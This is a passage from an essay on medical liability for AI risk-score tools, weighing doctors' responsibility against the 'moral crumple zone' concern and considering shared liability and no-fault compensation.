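The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, says in its 2024 guidance on AI that doctors are responsible for how they use it and for responding appropriately to its recommendations. There are good arguments for this. The reviewing doctor is the only person involved who meets the patient, and she has the authority to depart from the score. If she could blame the software for every mistake, she would have less reason to check it, and a patient would have to pursue a distant company over a decision made in the consulting room.

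The reviewing doctor may be blamed for an error she could not have detected. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they bear the responsibility for a failure in a system they barely controlled. In *Calibrating AI Reliance* (2025), Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers argue that society expects doctors to know exactly when to trust AI and when to override it, which may be more than any human can do. Fear of liability can also make oversight worse. Van Kolfschooten notes that doctors may not feel free to challenge an automated decision if they are unsure who will be responsible for the result.

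The objection is convincing for hidden faults. The doctors who used the faulty QRISK2 calculator had little chance of noticing the error, and punishing them would not have repaired it. But the objection does not excuse a doctor who never asked about smoking or who used the equation on a patient it excludes. Each party should be responsible for the errors it has the power to find and correct. The doctor should answer for the inputs she can check and the advice she gives, the hospital for the tool it chose and the time it allowed, and the developer for the calculation.

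In negligence cases, courts consider what a reasonable doctor could have noticed, which in principle comes close to this division. In practice, the patient knows his doctor's name but may not know that software was involved. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* proposes paying injured patients without requiring them to prove fault. That would spare both patient and doctor an argument about whether she should have caught the error. Administrators of a no-fault scheme would still have to decide which heart attacks to attribute to a wrong ten-year score, which nobody can know for most patients.
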